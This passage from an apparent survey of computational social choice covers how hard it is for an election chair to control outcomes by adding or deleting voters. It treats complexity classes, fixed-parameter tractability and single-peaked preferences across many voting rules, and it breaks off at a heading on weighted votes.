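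Under Dodgson, Kemeny and Young, deciding whether a given candidate wins is complete for the class Θ₂ᵖ. A computer could solve any problem in this class in polynomial time if it could send a batch of questions, all at once, to a machine that answers NP questions correctly. The class contains both NP and coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have quickly checkable proofs. Control is at least as hard as deciding whether a candidate wins, because the two problems are the same when the chair can't add or delete any voters. *Hybrid Elections Broaden Complexity-Theoretic Resistance to Control* lists constructive voter control under all three rules as Θ₂ᵖ-hard. Unless NP equals coNP, these problems are outside NP.

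In *Very Hard Electoral Control Problems* (2018), Fitzsimmons, Hoover and colleagues showed that control can be harder still. The relevant class is Σ₂ᵖ, or "sigma-two-p", which contains Θ₂ᵖ. Solving an NP problem means deciding whether some choice passes a quick test, while solving a typical Σ₂ᵖ problem means deciding whether there is a choice to which no reply succeeds. In the standard example, the input is a logical formula with two groups of variables, x and y, and the task is to decide whether some setting of the x variables makes the formula false for every setting of the y variables. Displaying such a setting is not enough to prove that it works, because a doubter would still have to confirm that no setting of the y variables makes the formula true.

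Under Young's rule, for example, the chair chooses voters to delete, and the plan works only if no rival then needs fewer further deletions than p. All the standard control problems for the three rules are in Σ₂ᵖ, because a computer could guess the plan and then check the winner with an oracle for NP problems.

Proving that a problem is among the hardest in the class requires translating from another problem already known to be that hard, and few simple ones were available. Fitzsimmons and colleagues therefore created new ones. One asks whether, in a network with a marked point, deleting at most k points can make the marked point a member of a largest possible set of points with no links between them. Checking that a set is largest adds the second layer, because it requires ruling out every larger set. They translated this problem into elections to prove that both CCAV and CCDV are Σ₂ᵖ-complete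 under Young's rule, in the model that allows p to tie.

Their voter results for the other two rules, Kemeny and Dodgson, are weaker. The usual translation into a Kemeny election uses two voters to represent each link of a network, so the chair can't add a link by adding one voter. For Kemeny, they proved that CCAV is Σ₂ᵖ-complete only in a variant where voters may leave candidates off their ballots, which lets one voter represent a link. For Dodgson, they proved Σ₂ᵖ-completeness for adding and deleting candidates, but not for adding or deleting voters. They conjecture that every standard control problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under all three rules. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) considers a chair who wants a particular complete ranking to be the Kemeny result. It proves Σ₂ᵖ-completeness for deleting candidates and leaves the voter versions as conjectures.

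The higher class also affects which tools a chair can use. Programs that solve logical formulas often work well on NP-complete problems, but a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem can't be translated compactly into a single such formula unless NP and Σ₂ᵖ are equal. Fitzsimmons and colleagues instead used answer set programming, in which the user describes the conditions a solution must meet and a general solver searches for one. They tested it on adding candidates under Kemeny's rule, using 215 elections from a library of real preference data. With limits of one hour and 16 gigabytes of memory per election, the solver solved 114. It ran out of memory on 56 of the other 101, and elections with only about ten candidates could be too large.

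### The four problems across voting rules

*Control in Computational Social Choice* has a table covering all four voter problems for plurality, Borda, Condorcet and Schulze, and its results match those below. "NPC" stands for NP-complete. Ranked pairs and instant-runoff break ties using a fixed order.

| Rule | CCAV | CCDV | DCAV | DCDV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | P | P | P | P |
| k-approval | P if k ≤ 3, otherwise NPC | P if k ≤ 2, otherwise NPC | P | P |
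| k-veto | P if k ≤ 2, otherwise NPC | P if k ≤ 3, otherwise NPC | P | P |
| Borda | NPC | NPC | P | P |
| Approval, range, normalised range | NPC | NPC | P | P |
| Bucklin, fallback | NPC | NPC | P | P |
| Condorcet | NPC, no approximation | NPC, no approximation | P | P |
| Copeland, maximin | NPC | NPC | NPC | NPC |
| Schulze, ranked pairs | NPC | NPC | NPC | NPC |
| Instant-runoff | Conjectured hard | Conjectured hard | Conjectured hard | Conjectured hard |
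| Young | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Θ₂ᵖ-hard | Θ₂ᵖ-hard |
| Kemeny, Dodgson | Θ₂ᵖ-hard | Θ₂ᵖ-hard | Θ₂ᵖ-hard | Θ₂ᵖ-hard |

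## Which features of an election make the hard cases tractable?

An NP-hardness proof puts no limit on the number of candidates, the number of voters, or the number of voters who can be added or deleted. In real elections, at least one of these numbers is often small. A presidential race may have five serious candidates, a committee may have a dozen members, and a campaign may be able to drive only ten people to the polls. Parameterized complexity studies how a problem's difficulty depends on one such quantity, called the parameter, separately from the size of the input. A parameter can also describe the votes themselves, such as how far they depart from a shared left–right order.

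### Two ways of being slow

Suppose the chair may add k of 1,000 absent voters. One method tries every set of k voters. Another, for comparison, takes 2^k × n³ steps, where n is the number of absent voters. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, and with one step per set, they would take this long:

| k | Sets of k voters | Trying every set | 2^k × n³ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^8 | 0.2 seconds | 8 seconds |
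| 5 | 8.3 × 10^12 | 2.3 hours | 32 seconds |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10^23 | 8 million years | 17 minutes |
| 100 | 6.4 × 10^139 | 2 × 10^123 years | 4 × 10^22 years |

The first method takes roughly n^k steps, where n is the number of absent voters and k is the parameter. With k = 10, doubling n makes this method take over 1,000 times as long. The same doubling makes the second method take eight times as long, whatever k is.

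A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some method solves it in at most f(k) × n^c steps, where k is the parameter, n is now the input size, f can be any computable function, and c is the same for every k. The larger class XP also allows the exponent of n to grow with k. All four voter control problems are in XP when the parameter is the budget and the winner is quick to compute, because the chair can try every set of voters the budget allows. A problem in FPT may still take too long to solve in practice. Bui and colleagues give the example of a 2^k × n³ running time, which may be useless at k = 100.

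To argue that a problem is not FPT, researchers again use reductions, with the extra condition that the new parameter depends only on the old one. Finding k Facebook users who are all friends with each other is complete for a class called W[1]. Dominating Set, the problem of finding k users such that everyone else is a friend of at least one of them, is complete for W[2]. FPT is contained in W[1], W[1] in W[2], and all three in XP. If any W[1]-hard problem were FPT, every problem in W[1] would be too, and most researchers doubt that this is the case.

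### Few candidates

Three candidates can be ranked in only six ways, so the chair only has to choose how many voters with each ranking to add.

Suppose the rule is Borda, and the registered voters give p 48 points, a 54 and b 48. To become the only winner, p has to gain at least seven points on a and one on b. There are 33 absent voters:

| Number to add | Ranking | Absent voters | p's gain on a | p's gain on b |
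|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | p, a, b | 2 | +1 | +2 |
| x₂ | p, b, a | 1 | +2 | +1 |
| x₃ | b, p, a | 5 | +1 | −1 |
| x₄ | a, p, b | 5 | −1 | +1 |
| x₅ | a, b, p | 10 | −2 | −1 |
| x₆ | b, a, p | 10 | −1 | −2 |

The chair's task is an integer program with six variables. Minimise x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆, subject to these conditions:

- x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − x₄ − 2x₅ − x₆ ≥ 7, so that p overtakes a.
- 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + x₄ − x₅ − 2x₆ ≥ 1, so that p overtakes b.
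- Each variable is a whole number from 0 to the number of absent voters of that kind.

One absent voter gives p two points on a and the others give at most one, so five voters can gain at most six points. The chair must therefore add at least six voters. Adding both voters of the first kind, the one of the second kind and three of the third kind gains p seven points on a and two on b. The final scores are 57 for p, 56 for a and 55 for b. The three voters of the third kind like b best, but they help p because they rank a last.

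To delete voters instead, the chair lets the variables count registered voters and reverses the sign of every gain.

The 33 absent voters form about 8.6 billion sets, but there are only 26,136 ways to choose how many voters of each kind to add, which a computer can check immediately. This becomes slow with more candidates. Since m candidates have m! possible rankings, n absent voters allow up to about n^(m!) combinations. The exponent is 24 with four candidates and 120 with five. Checking every combination takes polynomial time for any fixed number of candidates, but this shows only that the problem is in XP.

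### Lenstra's theorem

A 1983 theorem by Lenstra puts the problem in FPT. It gives a method for solving integer programs in time that may grow steeply with the number of variables but only polynomially with the length of the rest of the input, including the numbers of voters.

The method treats each variable as a dimension of space. The conditions define a region with flat sides, and the chair has a plan if the region contains a point with whole-number coordinates. After a suitable change of coordinates, the region is either so fat that it must contain such a point or thin in some direction. If it is thin, all its whole-number points lie on a few parallel slices, and the number of slices depends only on the number of dimensions. Each slice has one dimension fewer, so the method can be repeated on each slice until no dimensions are left.

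Since there are m! variables, this makes voter control under Borda fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues show that the same approach works for plurality, veto and every other scoring rule whose points are quick to compute. It also works for Dodgson's rule, under which even finding the winner is hard in general. Their program has separate variables for adding, deleting and bribing voters, so it can handle all three at once. If the chair can also change who stands, an outer loop tries every set of candidates.

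The paper adds that the method would be hard to use in practice, because its running time grows very fast with the number of candidates, and that a real attacker should design an algorithm for the particular problem. It treats the result mainly as showing that nobody can prove these problems W[1]-hard for the number of candidates unless FPT = W[1].

The program may still be useful, because it needs variables only for the rankings that absent voters cast. Ten candidates have 3,628,800 possible rankings, but 1,000 absent voters can cast at most 1,000 of them. A commercial solver may be able to solve a program of that size, although it isn't guaranteed to do so quickly.

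### Guessing who beats whom

Under Copeland, a candidate's score depends on which contests it wins, and a single list of linear conditions may not capture this. The chair can instead go through every possible table of contest results. Each pair of candidates has three possible results, so there are 27 tables for three candidates and 59,049 for five. For each table that makes p win, an integer program checks whether adding or deleting voters can produce exactly those results.

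With three candidates and half a point for a tie, p is the sole winner in seven of the 27 tables. The chair therefore runs at most seven programs with six variables each. The number of tables depends only on the number of candidates, so the whole procedure is still FPT.

For Maximin, the chair instead guesses which rival gives each candidate its worst result, which takes at most m^m attempts. With these rivals fixed, each score is a sum of variables, so the chair can compare the scores using linear conditions.

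Schulze and ranked pairs also depend on the sizes of the victories. The chair can't try every table of margins, because the number of possible margins grows with the number of voters. Hemaspaandra, Lavaee and Menton (2012) solved this in *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting Are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* by guessing the outline of a proof that p wins.

The Schulze rule compares the strongest chains between candidates, so the outline includes one chain from p to each rival. For every chain from that rival back to p, it also includes a weak link, a contest whose margin must be no larger than any margin on p's chain. The integer program then checks whether the chair can make all these comparisons true.

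With three candidates, p has two possible chains to a, one direct and one through b. The direct chain from a back to p has one link, and the chain back through b has two, either of which could be the weak one. That makes four outlines for p against a and four for p against b, which combine in 16 ways. The paper's outlines are longer because they also prove who else wins and who loses, but their number still depends only on the number of candidates.

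For ranked pairs, the outline describes each round as the rule settles one contest after another. The method works with any tie-breaking order that is quick to compute. Parkes and Xia had suggested that ranked pairs might be preferable to Schulze because it resists more kinds of attack. With few candidates, that advantage largely disappears, and Hemaspaandra and colleagues call the resistance of both rules "quite fragile".

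### Faster algorithms

Lenstra's original bound on the running time has a factor of about 2^(N³) for N variables. Kannan reduced this to roughly N^N in 1987, and Reis and Rothvoss reduced it to roughly (log N)^N in 2023. These expressions omit constants in the exponents. With those constants set to 1, the 120 variables that five candidates require give a factor of about 10^249 under Kannan's bound and about 10^82 under the newer one, both too large to guarantee a practical running time.

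The main obstacle is that the number of variables is m!, which makes the running time exponential in m!. *Parameterized Algorithmics for Computational Social Choice* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2014) lists avoiding this as one of nine challenges for the field. Knop, Koutecký and Mnich did so in 2017 with a program made of many small, similar blocks that share only a few conditions. Its running time is exponential in a power of m instead. The method covers scoring rules, maximin, Bucklin, fallback and rules such as Copeland that depend only on who beats whom. The power is still so high that the advance is mainly theoretical.

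### Few voters

If there are few voters, the chair can try every subset. Thirty absent voters have about a billion subsets, and testing each one takes one count of the ballots. All four problems are therefore FPT with respect to the total number of voters, under any rule whose winners are quick to compute. When the chair is adding voters, only the number of absent voters has to be small, because the registered voters only need to be counted.

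The method is less useful if finding the winner is itself hard. *Elections with Few Voters* (2014) cites proofs that finding the winner remains NP-hard under several rules even with a constant number of voters.

When the chair deletes voters, few might remain even though the electorate is large. Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, gives the example of an organisation that picks a small group of employees or experts to vote on behalf of everyone. Using the number of remaining voters as the parameter doesn't help under Condorcet. Yang points out that a 2013 proof by Liu and Zhu shows the problem is W[2]-hard. In that proof, a dominating set of size s corresponds to an election with 2s + 1 remaining voters, so choosing five voters corresponds to finding a dominating set of size two. For any fixed number of remaining voters, the chair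 could still try every group of that size, but the exponent in the running time grows with the size of the group.

### Small budgets

*Elections with Few Voters* notes that control problems usually remain hard even when the budget is small. This seems the most natural parameter to consider, since few campaigns can influence many people.

CCAV and CCDV under approval voting are W[2]-hard when the parameter is the budget. The proof reduces from set cover, which is W[2]-complete when the parameter is the number of chosen sets, and turns each cover of k sets into a successful plan with k voters. The sets can have any size, so even with a budget of three, the chair may need to find three sets that together contain 1,000 elements. The exact-cover proof doesn't establish this hardness, because a small budget makes its whole instance small. A budget of k comes with 3k elements, so a budget of three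 means nine elements and at most 84 different triples.

The election that this proof builds for CCAV has no registered voters, so limiting their number as well as the budget doesn't make the problem easier. The hard part is choosing which voters to add from a large pool of unregistered ones.

Approval voting is hard for FPT algorithms, but the greedy method still finds a plan within a logarithmic factor of the smallest. Bui and colleagues remark on this combination because a problem that is hard for FPT algorithms might be expected to be hard to approximate too. Under Condorcet, CCAV is hard in both ways. It has no useful approximation, and it is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the budget plus the number of registered voters. CCDV under Condorcet is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the budget. Yang credits both W[1]-hardness results to a 2009 paper by Liu, Feng, Zhu and Luan.

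The pattern continues under other rules:

- **Fallback:** Erdélyi and Fellows (2010), in *Parameterized Control Complexity in Fallback Voting*, proved CCAV and CCDV W[2]-hard by reductions from Dominating Set. The destructive problems are in P, so they are FPT for any parameter.
- **Maximin:** Liu and Zhu proved voter control W[1]-hard, as Hemaspaandra and colleagues report.
- **Schulze:** Hemaspaandra and colleagues found voter control W[2]-hard, even though it is FPT for the number of candidates.

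Under plurality, the ordinary problems of adding or deleting voters are easy, but constructive control is hard even for small budgets if each added voter brings a group of followers, according to *On the Computational Complexity of Variants of Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (2017).

### Why 3-approval is an exception

The problem of deleting voters under 3-approval is NP-complete, but it is tractable when the chair can delete only a few voters. Suppose the limit is ten. Deleting a voter helps only if that voter does not approve of p, and ten such ballots contain 30 approvals. Every rival who is tied with p or ahead must lose at least one approval, so the chair cannot make p win if there are more than 30 such rivals.

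If 30 or fewer rivals must lose votes, the chair can ignore the others. Each useful ballot contains one, two or three of these rivals, so there are at most 4,525 kinds of useful ballot. The chair never needs more than ten ballots of any one kind, so at most 45,250 voters matter, however large the electorate is. That leaves too many sets of ten voters to try one by one, but an integer program for the problem has only 4,525 variables and 30 conditions on the rivals.

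Researchers call such a reduced input a kernel. Its size depends only on the parameter, so searching it exhaustively is enough to prove that the problem is FPT.

Adding voters under 4-approval is also FPT for the budget, for a similar reason. Each useful ballot supports p and three rivals. Suppose a very large group of these ballots all share some rivals and have no other rivals in common. The chair can replace any one of them in a plan with another whose remaining rivals appear nowhere else in the plan, so the chair can discard one ballot from the group. A theorem of Erdős and Rado guarantees that such a group exists whenever there are enough different ballots, so the chair can repeat this step until the number left has a limit that depends only on the budget.

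The same arguments work for k-approval and k-veto with any fixed k, because each ballot approves or vetoes only k candidates. Under approval voting, however, one ballot can leave out a thousand rivals, so even if the chair can add or delete only ten voters, there is no limit on how many rivals the chair's preferred candidate may have to overtake.

### Voting through an agenda

Parliaments often vote on proposals in a fixed order, called an agenda. Yang studied two such procedures. The amendment procedure, common in the United States, the United Kingdom, Finland and Switzerland, pits the first two proposals against each other, then the winner against the third, and so on. The successive procedure, used in Germany, Denmark, the Czech Republic and elsewhere, considers each proposal in turn and adopts it if a majority prefers it to all the later ones.

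In the seven-member society, both procedures choose d when the agenda is a, b, c, d. In the amendment procedure, b beats a, c beats b, and d beats c. In the successive procedure, a, b and c are each rejected because no majority prefers them to all the alternatives that come later. When the agenda is reversed, both procedures choose b.

Voters can also be added or deleted by persuading members to attend or abstain. Under the amendment procedure, the first candidate on the agenda must beat every other candidate in turn, so it wins exactly when it is the Condorcet winner. Constructive control, which aims to make a candidate win, is therefore as hard as under Condorcet voting. The two destructive problems, preventing a candidate from winning by adding voters or by deleting them, are in P.

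Coming last means facing only one opponent, but the chair's problem is still hard. Yang's proof for CCAV works with the familiar triples abc, cde, def, fgh and ghi. The candidates are p, q and the nine elements, and the agenda is q, then a to i, then p. There are six registered voters:

- Four rank q first, then the elements, then p.
- One ranks p first, then the elements, then q.
- One ranks the elements first, then p, then q.

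Each triple has one absent voter, who ranks the six elements outside the triple first, then p, then q, then the triple's own elements. The chair may add three voters.

After three additions, p beats q by 5 votes to 4, but every element still beats p. So p can win only if q first eliminates all nine elements. An element in at least one of the chosen triples loses to q by at least 5 votes to 4. An element in none of them beats q by 5 to 4, and then either it or a later element defeats p. The chosen triples must therefore cover all nine elements, and only abc, def and ghi do. The chosen triples may overlap here, so they can be replaced by sets of any size, as in set cover. The problem is W[2]-hard for the budget and the number of registered voters combined.

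Another parameter is the number of candidates who come before p, the candidate the chair wants to stop, on the agenda. When this number is small, destructive control under the amendment procedure is tractable. The chair can either have p eliminated by the time its turn comes, which depends on the few contests among p and its predecessors, or find one later candidate who at least ties with p. The chair tries each later candidate separately, guesses the results among this small group, and checks each guess with an integer program. If p comes last, the group includes everyone, and destructive control by adding or by deleting voters is hard when the parameter is the budget.

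Under the successive procedure, the same parameter makes constructive control FPT. Suppose p is third on an agenda of 100 candidates. For each of the first three candidates, all that matters about a voter is whether they prefer some later candidate to that one, so there are eight kinds of voter. For p to win, at least half the voters must prefer some later candidate to the first, at least half must prefer some later candidate to the second, and fewer than half must prefer some later candidate to p. If p is last, CCAV is W[1]-hard and CCDV is W[2]-hard when the parameter is the budget. The destructive problems are in P wherever p is on the agenda.

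Yang concludes that the amendment procedure resists voter control better than the successive procedure does, but is worse at resisting changes to the list of candidates. A stricter version, full amendment, elects the first candidate on the agenda who beats everyone after them. Destructive voter control under full amendment can be NP-hard even if only a constant number of candidates come before the targeted one on the agenda.

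Yang also derived lower bounds implying that, for several of these problems, the chair can do little better than try every set of voters. These bounds are conditional on the Exponential Time Hypothesis or a stronger version of it. The W[1]- and W[2]-hardness proofs do not use either hypothesis.

### Results by rule and parameter

In the table, "few voters" refers to the total number of registered and absent voters, and the last column covers only constructive control. A dash means that none of the results above settles the case.

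| Rule | Few candidates | Few voters | Small budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-approval and k-veto, k fixed | FPT | FPT | FPT |
| Approval | FPT | FPT | W[2]-hard |
| Borda | FPT | FPT | – |
| Condorcet | FPT | FPT | W[1]-hard |
| Fallback | FPT | FPT | W[2]-hard |
| Copeland, ranked pairs | FPT | FPT | – |
| Maximin | FPT | FPT | W[1]-hard |
| Schulze | FPT | FPT | W[2]-hard |
| Amendment | FPT | FPT | W[2]-hard |
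| Successive | FPT | FPT | W[1]-hard for CCAV, W[2]-hard for CCDV |

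## Does the hardness survive when voters agree on a left-right order?

The hardness proofs so far allow voters to rank or approve of the candidates in any combination. Real voters may be more predictable. If one issue dominates an election, someone who ranks the most left-wing candidate first is unlikely to rank the most right-wing one second. When voters' preferences follow a left-right order like this, the chair can find the smallest plan in polynomial time under several voting rules.

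### Candidates on a line

Suppose five candidates differ only in the top tax rate they propose: a wants 20%, b 30%, c 40%, d 50% and e 60%. Place them in that order on a line, and plot how much one voter likes each candidate as a height above the line. For a voter whose ideal rate is 40%, the heights rise from a through b to a peak at c, then fall through d to e. This voter cannot rank a above b or e above d, but may rank the candidates c, d, b, e, a or c, b, a, d, e, because the line does not determine how candidates on opposite sides of the peak compare. Of the 120 possible rankings, 16 have a single peak on this line.

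An election is single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on one line so that each voter likes candidates less the further they are in either direction from that voter's favorite, or peak. Different voters may have different peaks. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe give a rule of thumb in *The Complexity of Manipulative Actions in Single-Peaked Societies*: among any three candidates, nobody ranks the middle one last. The seven-member society fails this test on every line. Among a, b and c, voter 1 ranks b last, voter 3 ranks a last and voter 5 ranks c last, so none of the three can be in the middle.

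An approval ballot is single-peaked if the approved candidates form an unbroken stretch of the left-right line. A voter may approve of b, c and d, for example, but not of b and d without c. *Map of Elections* (2024) gives an equivalent definition based on rankings, in which each voter approves of everyone above some point in a single-peaked ranking. This leaves no gap because the top two, three or more candidates in such a ranking are always next to each other on the line.

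Most of the research assumes that the chair knows the left-right order. This assumption matters little, because polynomial-time algorithms can find a suitable order or show that none exists.

### Choosing approval ballots from one side

Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009), in *The Shield that Never Was*, proved that CCAV and CCDV under approval voting, both NP-complete in general, are in P when the ballots are single-peaked. Suppose the candidates stand in the order a, b, p, c, d and have 12, 9, 10, 11 and 13 approvals from registered voters. These voters are absent:

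| Approved candidates | Number of absent voters |
|---|---|
| b, p | 1 |
| a, b, p | 3 |
| p, c | 1 |
| a, b, p, c | 2 |
| p, c, d | 2 |

To become the only winner, p has to gain three approvals on a, two on c and four on d. The chair ignores any absent voter who does not approve of p, then works outwards from p, first to the right and then to the left:

1. The nearest rival on the right who is level with p or ahead is c. Only ballots that stop at p help against c, and the chair needs two. It prefers those that reach least far to the left, so it adds the voter for b and p, then one of the voters for a, b and p. Now p has 12 approvals, c has 11, and a and d have 13 each.
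2. The next rival ahead of p on the right is d. Any ballot that stops before d helps, and the chair again needs two. It adds the voter for p and c, then another for a, b and p. Now p has 14 approvals and d has 13.
3. On the left, b has 12 approvals, but a is level with p at 14. The chair adds a voter for p, c and d, whose ballot leaves out a. The final scores are 15 for p, 14 for a and d, 13 for c and 12 for b.

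The plan uses five voters. At least three added voters must leave out a, at least four must leave out d, and only two absent voters leave out both, so the minimum is 3 + 4 − 2 = 5.

In step 2, c is already behind p and can never catch up, because every added voter approves of p. The chair can therefore ignore how far the ballots reach towards d and compare only their left ends. The ballot that reaches less far to the left is always at least as good. So the ballot for p and c, which helps p against a, is at least as good as the ballot for a, b and p, which helps p against c.

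The order of the steps also matters. A chair who began with d could add the voters for p and c and for b and p, then both voters for a, b, p and c. That would put p ahead of d but leave c tied with p, and the chair would end up adding six voters.

The method for deleting voters is similar. The ballots worth deleting leave out p, so each lies entirely on one side of p. The chair finds the nearest rival who is tied with p or ahead, and deletes ballots that include that rival, starting with those that reach furthest from p.

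### Why the puzzle no longer fits

In the exact-cover proof for adding voters, each absent voter approves of p and three rivals. If a ballot can have no gaps in the left-right order, those rivals must be the three nearest p on the left, the three nearest on the right, or the nearest two on one side and one on the other. Only four such ballots exist, and together they include only six rivals, so they cannot represent a puzzle with nine elements.

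The deletion proof uses ballots for three rivals without p, and these can fit a line if each triple consists of neighbours, as the familiar triples abc, cde, def, fgh and ghi do. But a puzzle made only of such triples is trivial to solve. Here, only abc covers a. Choosing it rules out cde, which also contains c, so def must cover d and ghi must cover the rest. A hard puzzle also needs triples such as a, e and i, which would leave gaps on the line.

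Brandt, Brill and colleagues (2015), in *Bypassing Combinatorial Protections*, generalize from such cases that NP-hardness proofs may rely on collections of votes too intricate to occur in a single-peaked electorate. However, the failure of one construction does not show that a problem is easy, since another might work. The interval algorithm settles the question for approval voting.

### The voter in the middle

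Under Condorcet, the chair needs to know only whether each voter's favourite is p, someone to the left of p or someone to the right. Candidate p wins exactly when fewer than half the voters have a favourite on the left and fewer than half have one on the right. If half or more have a favourite on the right, they all prefer p's right-hand neighbour to p, so p does not beat that neighbour. If fewer than half do, a majority have p or someone further left as their favourite, and they all prefer p to everyone on the right. The same argument applies to candidates on the left.

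Suppose 30 voters peak to the left of p, 10 at p and 50 to the right. The chair can make p the winner by adding 11 voters who peak at p or to the left, or by deleting 11 who peak to the right. In general, the chair first adds voters who rank p first, since they help p against candidates on both sides, and then adds voters from the side with fewer voters.

With an odd number of voters, the winner is the favourite of the median voter, the one in the middle when voters are ordered from left to right by their favourite candidates. This rule gives no voter a reason to misreport their preferences. As Faliszewski and colleagues point out, this does not protect the rule against control, and a chair can still move the median by changing who votes.

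With an even number of voters, the two middle voters may have different favourites. Those two candidates and everyone between them are then weak Condorcet winners, which means each beats or ties with every rival. Brandt and colleagues proved that CCAV and CCDV are in P for every rule that elects exactly the weak Condorcet winners in single-peaked elections. These rules include maximin, Young, Kemeny and Llull's version of Copeland, in which a tie earns a full point. The complexity drops most for Young's rule, for which both problems are Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general.

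### Why Borda stays hard

Constructive voter control under Borda remains hard even when voters' preferences are single-peaked. Yang describes this as the first such hardness result for a natural rule whose voters all have equal weight.

In the CCAV proof for the nine-element puzzle, p is in the middle of the line, and each element has one candidate on each side of p: i, h, …, b, a, p, a′, b′, …, h′, i′. Each absent voter ranks p first, then the pairs in order from the middle outwards. Within each pair, the right-hand candidate comes first if the element is in the voter's triple, and the left-hand candidate comes first if it isn't. For example, the ranking for the triple a, e and h starts p, a′, a, b, b′, c, c′, d, d′, e′, e. Every such ranking has a single peak, and the nine choices between left and right can represent any triple.

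The elements a to i have the numbers 1 to 9. With each added voter, p gains 2x points on the right-hand candidate for element x, or 2x − 1 if the voter's triple contains x. That candidate leads p by 6x − 1 points among the registered voters, and the chair may add three voters. If t of the three chosen triples contain x, p gains 6x − t points in total, so p catches up only if t is at most 1. This must hold for every element, so the triples cannot overlap. Three triples that do not overlap cover all nine elements, so p can tie for first exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

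An approval ballot is fully described by its two ends, and the Condorcet result depends only on which side of p each voter's peak lies. Borda scores depend on every choice a voter makes between left and right while ranking the candidates, and those choices are enough to encode the puzzle used to prove hardness.

Borda control does become easy if each voter has a least favourite point on the order instead of a favourite one, as might happen when a town chooses where along a road to put a rubbish tip. Yang proved that CCAV and CCDV for Borda are in P when every ranking is the reverse of a single-peaked one.

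### A few stray voters

Even in an election about taxes, some people may vote on a candidate's religion or hairstyle, so their ballots may not fit the left-right order. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra call voters whose ballots do not fit "mavericks" in *The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2011). They proved that CCAV and CCDV under approval voting stay in P if the number of mavericks grows no faster than the logarithm of the input size.

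The chair tries every set of mavericks to add or delete. For each set, the chair leaves the other mavericks alone and runs the interval algorithm on the non-maverick voters. Twenty mavericks require about a million runs, and each additional maverick doubles that number. When the chair is adding voters, only mavericks in the absent pool count toward this total, because those already registered affect only the starting scores. The same approach works for Condorcet.

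The problem becomes NP-hard again if the number of mavericks can grow as fast as some fixed root of the input size, such as the tenth root. This is because any hard approval election stays hard after adding a vast number of registered voters who approve of nobody. Their empty ballots fit any left-right order and change no scores, but they make the mavericks a tiny share of the electorate, so the difficulty depends on the number of mavericks rather than their share.

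Small departures by everyone can do more damage than large departures by a few:

- **Pairs of similar candidates:** Yang and Guo, in *Controlling Elections with Bounded Single-Peaked Width*, let small groups of candidates share a position on the line, so that voters may order the members of a group as they like. With groups of two, constructive voter control under Copeland is already NP-hard, except possibly in Llull's version.
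- **More than one peak:** In *The Control Complexity of r-Approval*, the same researchers found that most of the general NP-completeness results for approving a fixed number of candidates return when each voter may have two or three peaks.
- **More than one line:** Yang, in *On the Complexity of Constructive Control Under Nearly Single-Peaked Preferences*, lets each voter fit any one of k lines. Most of the problems studied are NP-hard for a very small k. Both Condorcet problems are exceptions, as is adding voters when each approves of a fixed number of candidates. These are fixed-parameter tractable in k.

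### Lining up the voters instead

In some elections, the voters rather than the candidates form a natural line. Suppose voters are lined up by income and compare tax plans. For any two plans, the poorer voters may prefer one and the richer voters the other, so that the preference switches at most once along the line. If this holds for every pair of candidates, the election is single-crossing. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) notes that some single-peaked elections are not single-crossing, and vice versa.

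The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) reports that Magiera and Faliszewski studied control in these elections. For Condorcet, the median argument still works. The voters who prefer p to a given rival are all at one end of the line, so those who rank p first form an unbroken block. If there are any such voters, p wins exactly when fewer than half of all voters are to the left of the block and fewer than half are to the right. The chair again has only three kinds of voter to count. If no current voter ranks p first, the chair tries each absent voter who ranks p first as the first one to add.

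Allowing each pair of candidates to switch order twice removes much of this structure. *Voting in Two-Crossing Elections* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2022) showed that such electorates can produce any pattern of head-to-head margins, which makes Kemeny's rule NP-hard again. But it also gave a polynomial-time method for computing every candidate's Young score, the fewest voters that must be deleted to make the candidate a weak Condorcet winner, so this kind of control by deleting voters remains easy.

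### How often do real ballots fit a line?

Brandt and colleagues write that votes in American presidential elections, on the US Supreme Court and in hiring meetings are often strikingly close to single-peaked. Studies of complete sets of ballots give this claim less support. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2022) drew 500 elections from each of 12 datasets, each with 30 voters and 15 candidates. Only 1.3% of the elections were single-peaked and 2.3% single-crossing, and nearly all of these came from weekly rankings of fighters, which barely change from week to week.

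Few of the other elections came close to fitting a left-right order. In about half the elections, more than 23 of the 30 voters would have to be removed before the rest fit one. The "voters" were mostly sports results, music charts and statistical indicators, so the figures may be weak evidence about political opinion. With 15 candidates, a left-right order also allows only 16,384 of the roughly 1.3 trillion possible rankings.

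Elections with fewer candidates have not fit a left-right order any better. Boehmer and Schaar cite a study of five-candidate presidential elections at the American Psychological Association that found no evidence of such an order, and another in which 0.03% of three- and four-candidate elections built from Netflix ratings were single-peaked. Exact counts like these are a strict test, because a three-candidate election is single-peaked only if at least one candidate is nobody's last choice, and in a large electorate almost every candidate is ranked last by someone.

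Ballots that almost fit a left-right line are of limited help to the chair. If 99% of 100,000 absent voters fit a line, the other 1,000 are mavericks, and there are far too many sets of mavericks to try them all. With five candidates this hardly matters, because the chair can use an integer program whether or not the ballots fit a line. The interval algorithm would be most useful in elections with many candidates, but in the data so far, the ballots in those elections are usually far from fitting any line.

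## What changes when voters have weights, prices or followers?

In the problems so far, every ballot counts once, every voter uses one unit of the budget, and the chair adds or deletes each voter separately. But voters can have different weights, as when shareholders have a vote for each share. They can also have different prices, because a lift to the polls costs more than a leaflet, and they can have followers, because someone who decides to vote may bring a family along. Prices rarely change how hard the problem is, but weights make several rules hard to control even with three candidates, and followers make even plurality hard to control.

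### Votes with different weights

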